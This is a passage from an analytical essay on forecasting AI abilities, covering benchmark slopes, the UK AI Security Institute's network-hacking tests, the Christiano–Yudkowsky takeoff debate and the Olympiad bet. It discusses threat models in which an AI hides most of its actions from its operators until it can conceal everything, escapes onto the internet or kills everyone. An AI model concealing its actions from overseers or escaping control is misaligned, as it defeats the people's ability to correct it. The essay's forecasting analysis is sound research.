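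In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 230 that count towards the score. So few successes can barely separate one agent from another, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to completing each project, and converted the answers into Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the judges will prefer the higher-rated agent's work. These comparisons can detect progress even when both agents fail, and they showed models steadily improving while nearly all their projects were still unacceptable.

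In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had led Epoch AI's capability index a month earlier, scored about 21%.

The original 2.5% was compatible with a wide range of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster in October 2025 had correctly expected the capability index to rise by 14 points a year, or about 15 points over the next 13 months. The predicted score would still have depended on the slope:

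| Assumed slope | Predicted score in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.21 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 71% |

The second row fits Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the third is close to the result for Fable 5.2. A score of 2.5% gave no reason to prefer the second or third row to the first or last. Still, the forecaster had some useful information, since the benchmark had a starting score and its projects varied so much in difficulty that models were likely to master them gradually.

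### From no successes to success in every completed run

The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network gave no such starting point. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt to break into it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

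Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports counts of 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The typical successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

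The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup error by the institute that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

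If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. But the result only helps date the ability to take over this network from a foothold inside it. Starting from outside, the models might have needed longer or failed. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

The change between models may also be smaller than it looks. According to Thesis9, the institute cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. And a model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in 11 out of 11 runs about one time in twenty.

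Tests that allow more partial success show a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
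| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| The institute's network | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol already had considerable hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on most of these tests. The improvement appeared as a jump on the simulated network because that test is one long task that a model either completes or doesn't. In an attack of 32 equally hard steps, raising the success rate for each step from 85% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from under 1% to 72%.

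The institute could have inferred from the graded tests that a model might soon solve its network. It couldn't have predicted when, because no model had solved the network yet and nobody knew what score on the other tests would be high enough. Human ratings of difficulty would not have helped much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard FrontierCyber challenges than on easy ones.

Scores on hacking tests have risen quickly from zero before. Until April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, which test individual skills. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. But a fast rise on one test doesn't tell us when scores on another will start to rise. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's elite challenges, and those results are consistent with a first success coming within months or only after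 several years.

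## What slow and fast takeoff assume about the link between trends and abilities

People who expect a slow takeoff disagree with people who expect a fast one about whether gradual, measurable progress will come before the most important abilities, and about how quickly the world would change afterwards. Both groups can still agree about what happened on the AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

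### Christiano's and Yudkowsky's definitions

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first doubling over a complete four-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% Christiano takes as normal.

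A slow takeoff in this sense could still be very quick. If the growth rate doubles every year, from 6% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and then 100%, output more than doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If the growth rate triples every year instead, from about 1% to 4%, 11%, 33% and 100%, output rises by only 56% in the first four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will already transform the economy. On this view, a slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

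Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He did not recognise his view in that description. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth. He would accept Christiano's test if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a doubling of output. In that case, he is confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

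In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%, and the chance of something as extreme as Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano raised the 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of the new estimate was for outcomes close to the boundary between slow and fast, with less than 10% for a sudden leap. This writer therefore assigns most of the probability of fast takeoff to worlds that still have intermediate stages.

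### Three separate claims about smoothness

Arguments about takeoff often treat three claims as one: that general capability grows smoothly over time, that each particular ability follows smoothly from general capability, and that economic effects build up gradually. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The Epoch Capabilities Index could rise by 14 points every year even if the ability to take over a company network appeared between one model and the next. Companies could also take a decade to use an ability that appeared suddenly.

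Yudkowsky accepts that some part of the process will always be continuous, but he denies that this makes the results continuous. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost able to do so an hour earlier, but nobody could have drawn useful power from it then. DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods.

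His other examples concern behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it would lose that reason once it was certain it could hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could then greatly change its behaviour, and tests of the earlier system would have shown little sign of the change.

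Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano anticipates this example and replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things like power stations. Developers do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues that different circumstances might lead to a different curve, but not necessarily a smooth one, and that human evolution is at least an example of how a small change in design can open up many new domains at once.

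Christiano's reply is most convincing for abilities that developers measure and customers pay for, such as programming, where benchmark scores have risen fairly steadily. It is less convincing for abilities that developers don't try to improve, such as concealment, because nobody corrects shortfalls in them along the way. Benchmark correlations come mostly from abilities of the first kind, so they may make AI progress in general look smoother than it is.

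Christiano and Yudkowsky expect different economic effects for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks. Yudkowsky thinks world output will stay on trend until the end because many separate bottlenecks hold it back. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a later conversation with the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, he compares GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and has almost no economic value. If he is right, economic growth should be steady before either a fast or a slow takeoff, at least until the slow one is well under way.

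### The 2021 argument about smooth curves

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was about 100 times the size of GPT-2. Its loss fell as the scaling laws predicted, but it could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?" and argued that nothing in the standard language benchmarks would have led anyone to expect this ability.

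The question came up again in November 2021, when readers discussed the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. One commenter had plotted several years of language models' perplexity on a standard set of texts. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but ordinary progress would have reached the same level one or two years later, so the commenter concluded that it was not much of a discontinuity.

Gwern replied that perplexity answered the wrong question. In an imagined interview, Gwern asked a forecaster at what perplexity a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability would emerge next, and what a model ten times larger could do. The forecaster could only extend the perplexity trend. Gwern did accept some extrapolations, and in the 2020 essay had estimated from the graphs that models would solve benchmarks like WinoGrande by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. Models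 already scored well above chance on WinoGrande, whereas nobody had a graph for escaping onto the internet.

Yudkowsky agreed and made the point more general. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets would know where on the smooth trend each ability appears, and could use the trend to predict every jump. We have no such observations, so in terms of the item response model, we can project a model's capability but do not know the difficulty of the abilities we care about. Benchmarks on which every model scores zero are hard to forecast for the same reason.

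Christiano thought Gwern was attacking a position few people held, since forecasters usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, not just perplexity. He offered to make predictions about any benchmark, industry or revenue figure that Yudkowsky named, and if those were the wrong measures, he wanted to hear the right ones. Other participants asked Yudkowsky to name a discontinuity that would appear well before the end of the world and to bet on it.

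The commenter who had plotted perplexity also cited Google's chatbot, whose replies people had rated for how sensible and specific they were. The ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. The commenter found it suspicious that the quantities said to jump were so often ones nobody could measure. No one predicted GPT-3's new abilities, but this counts against gradualists only if they had predicted something else.

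Yudkowsky replied that milestones are much easier to recognise afterwards than to specify in advance. He offered one guess, that a network the size of GPT-3 could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if someone found the right way to train it. But he would not say when this would happen or whether it would be sudden. Christiano was not surprised by the prediction, so it could not help decide between their views.

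Later work supports part of each position. Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on several tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, as Christiano would have expected, but they needed data from some models that already scored slightly above chance. Gwern's criticism still applies to tasks where no model does better than chance. Yudkowsky's position is harder to test because he predicts jumps in unknown abilities at unknown times, which is consistent with almost any record of steady progress so far. That record is therefore little evidence for or against his view.

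### Inventions and industries

The two sides had figures for Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale. By DeepMind's figures, its later AlphaZero method was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate, but it took about five. After making some allowance for better hardware and for a measurement method that exaggerates large differences, Christiano guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

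He attributed this to how few people had been working on Go. One well-funded team can leap ahead in a small field, but such leaps become rarer as more money and people enter it. He saw deep learning as a young industry with a fairly clear path ahead, where each new idea was worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI could be more like the first aeroplane or the atomic bomb, a single invention that matters as soon as it works. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane needed years of improvement before it was important. The Manhattan Project also took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the United States would have needed to spend tens of billions more before the bomb was clearly better value than conventional weapons.

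The argument from investment depends on how broadly a field is defined. AI research was already growing quickly in 2016, but Go was a neglected part of it. An ability can likewise get little attention inside an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars, then improve abruptly when one developer decides to work on it. Christiano's account therefore gives a reason to expect average performance across many abilities to improve smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect this of any single ability.

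### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on only one clear disagreement, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the question as whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal in it under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six by his rule, in one of those years.

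At these odds, a gold medal would be twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, that person should favour Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), which was just enough for gold. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that the models used no tools or internet access. A year earlier, Google's specialised systems had solved four problems and reached silver level, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three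 days. The forecasting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved in December 2025. According to a comment on Christiano's post, it resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had said in advance that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He would take a gold medal as a sign that progress depends more on particular engineering efforts and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling.

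He also listed reasons not to read too much into it. There was almost no trend in Olympiad results to extrapolate, so the bet did not test trend extrapolation. Little money had gone into automated theorem proving, so it did not test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The bet mostly tested his intuition about an area he had never worked in.

The contest's mix of problems weakens the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and one of the specialised systems of 2024 had solved one rated 40. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems. If one of the five easier problems had been as hard as the sixth, both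 models would probably have missed gold, even with the same ability.

Epoch AI sees an advance in reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved. But going from four problems to five is a modest step, even though it was enough for a gold medal. The bet shows that Christiano expected this level of performance to come later than it did. It is much weaker evidence about whether abilities appear suddenly, because people who agree on the shape of progress can still disagree about its timing.

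### How long an ability takes to arrive

The item response model gives a way to calculate how sudden a transition would be. A score reaches 10% when the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty is −2.2, and 90% when it is +2.2. If α is the slope and g is the number of index points that the best model gains each year, the time in years from 10% to 90% is

$$T = \frac{4.39}{\alpha g}$$

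The difficulty does not appear in the formula. It determines when the transition happens but has no effect on how long it lasts.

People see progress only when a developer releases a model, so the length of the transition matters mainly relative to the time between releases. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 by June 2026 and Fable 5.1 by October, and it released Fable 5.2 in November. The table assumes a new best model every three months and shows the largest change that could occur between consecutive releases.

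| Slope | Time at 15 points a year | Largest change between releases | Time at 45 points a year | Largest change between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 months | 13% to 87% | 1.2 months | 0.4% to 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 9 months | 32% to 68% | 3 months | 10% to 90% |
| 0.2 | 18 months | 41% to 59% | 6 months | 25% to 75% |

At the current pace of progress, only the steepest of these curves produces something like a jump. At triple the pace, the middle curve does too, even though the ability still depends on capability in the same way. More frequent releases would make the steps between models smaller again, but a developer or government that needed nine months to prepare would still have only three months.

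The slopes that earlier sections quote for actual benchmarks, or use in examples of them, range from about 0.08 to 0.3. At 15 points a year, those slopes mean transitions of one to nearly four years. A single task can have a much steeper curve than a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

Task length can make the rise in success rates somewhat steeper, but its larger effect is to delay that rise. Suppose a task has 32 equally hard steps, a model must get every step right, and failures are independent. As capability rises, the chance of completing the whole task goes from 10% to 90% in about 70% of the time that a single step would take. With a slope of 0.2 for each step, the chance of completing all 32 reaches 50% about 19 points later than the chance of completing one, which is 15 months at the current pace. For this kind of task, measuring success on single steps would give more than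 a year's warning if no step is much harder than the others.

### Do uncorrelated improvements favour fast takeoff?

The commenter who took Vance's uncorrelated gains as a sign of fast takeoff reasoned that gains would be uncorrelated if tasks went from failure to near-perfect performance within a single increase in model size.

A simple model makes it possible to check this. Suppose every task jumps once, from 0 to 100%, and a share p of all tasks jumps in each step. A task that jumps in one step cannot jump in the next, so the product of its two gains is always zero. The covariance of the gains is then −p² and the variance of each is p(1 − p), which gives a correlation of

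$$r = \frac{-p^2}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 5% of tasks jump in each step, the correlation is −0.05, which would be hard to tell from zero in real data. If 20% jump, it is −0.25, and if half jump, it is −1. A correlation near zero therefore fits this model only when few tasks jump at a time. In that case the average score rises by just a few points per step, so mastering all the tasks takes many steps, even though each one is mastered abruptly.

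The data could also come from a less regular process. If jumps differ in size, the correlation moves closer to zero for any given p. Tasks that improve over two steps make it more positive, while noisy scores make it more negative. A measured correlation of zero could result from a mixture of these effects, so it does not show that transitions are narrow.

Even if every transition were narrow, the speed of AI progress as a whole would depend on how widely the difficulties of different abilities are spread. Take 100 tasks with a slope of 1, each of which rises from a score of 10% to 90% in 3.5 months. If their difficulties are spread evenly over 60 index points, the average score rises by 25 percentage points a year and takes about four years to go from bottom to top. If all the difficulties lie within 5 points of one another, most of the rise happens in well under a year.

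Christiano's and Yudkowsky's disagreement is partly about this spread. When Yudkowsky argues that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain opened up many domains at once, he is in effect arguing that many difficulties can lie close together. Cross-model correlations can't show whether they do, since two benchmarks can correlate strongly whether their difficulties are 5 points apart or 50. Even in the deep world, where one underlying ability drives every score, the difficulties could be close together or far apart.

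The economic effect of progress also depends on how abilities combine. If each of the 100 tasks is useful by itself, value grows with the average score. But if a job requires all of them, the model is worth little in that job until it masters the hardest one, so an average score of 99% could come just before a large economic change. A self-driving car that handles 99% of the road is in this situation. Gradual progress across tasks can therefore have an abrupt economic effect without any jump in general capability.

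### Has progress accelerated?

If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the yearly gain in capability could rise. Yudkowsky considers this one of the main reasons a slightly weaker AI might have far less effect than its successor. Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect such an acceleration with their capability scale. In simulated data, they usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, their method still gave a false positive 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions.

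A false alarm rate that high makes a single detection weak evidence. If the pace doubled in one period out of five and the method always detected it, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct, because 0.2 divided by (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) is 0.40. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

The estimated break in the real data came in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year on the original scale before it and 0.69 a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the paper's threshold of 2 for counting as an acceleration. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by a similar amount in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

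Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. One was a straight line, and others bent upwards. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

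Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fit each of these best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when the data were prepared in other ways, such as using only major releases. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which is based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML.

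Epoch AI notes that the measures showing faster progress focus on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

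Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. For takeoff, this uncertainty about the curve's shape matters more than the acceleration itself. If the index keeps gaining 14 points a year, it will rise by 42 points in three years, but if its pace doubled every year, it would gain 14, 28 and then 56 points, for a total of 98. A one-time change of training method would look like the first case and AI that increasingly speeds up its own development might look like the second, but there isn't yet enough data to distinguish them reliably.

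Lewis suspects that the steeper slopes of newer benchmarks could explain the acceleration. Many of these benchmarks test mathematics, coding and reasoning, and they appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If the index shifted partly towards skills that newer models were good at, steady progress could look like acceleration.

METR's time horizon could have the same problem, because it joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones. Progress appears to speed up at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks and their scores start to depend on the long ones. If the long tasks separate models more sharply, a constant rate of improvement would produce a bend there. The index and the time horizon would then agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows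 no bend, as this explanation predicts.

But WeirdML's straight line also fits Epoch AI's explanation, that developers had not trained for its conditions. A varied benchmark that stayed the same from 2022 to 2026 without reaching its floor or ceiling would be a better test, but few benchmarks last that long. Lewis calls the evidence for a measurement artefact far from conclusive. Even if there is an artefact, models did begin to improve faster on the newer kinds of test. The artefact would undermine claims about the pace of AI in general, but would matter less for forecasting scores on those tests.

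A doubling in the pace of benchmark progress in 2024 doesn't clearly favour either view of takeoff. Christiano's account leads us to expect progress to speed up over several years, and Yudkowsky's is compatible with almost any trend until an AI crosses the critical threshold.

### What past correlations are worth on each view

Neither view gives a reason to doubt score completion, which concerns only models that already exist.

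For abilities that no model has yet, someone who expects a slow takeoff should treat correlations as useful once the first partial successes appear. The success rate can take more than a year to rise from 1% to 50% on a shallow curve, which is long enough to notice the change and respond, but it may take only a few months on a steep one. Expecting a slow takeoff is therefore a reason to run tests that can detect a 1% success rate or give credit for completed steps. But it is no basis for predicting when models will gain an ability on which they all still score zero, because the difficulty of that ability is still unknown.

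Someone who expects a fast takeoff should give correlations very little weight in judging how far away the critical ability is. A smooth index and a factor that explains 90% of the variance would look the same one year before the threshold as ten years before it, so a strong general factor can't be cited as a sign that the threshold is near. A forecaster would need other evidence for that, such as how AI research responds to automation or the results of concealment tests.

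Most forecasters are unsure which view is right, and their uncertainty can matter more than the trend. Suppose an extrapolation implies a 2% chance that some dangerous ability will appear within a year. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that such extrapolations are worthless for this ability, and if they are, would put the chance of it appearing at 15%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15%, or 5.9%, and about three quarters of it comes from the case where the extrapolation is worthless. More benchmark data could improve the 2% estimate, but would do little to improve the 30% and 15% estimates.
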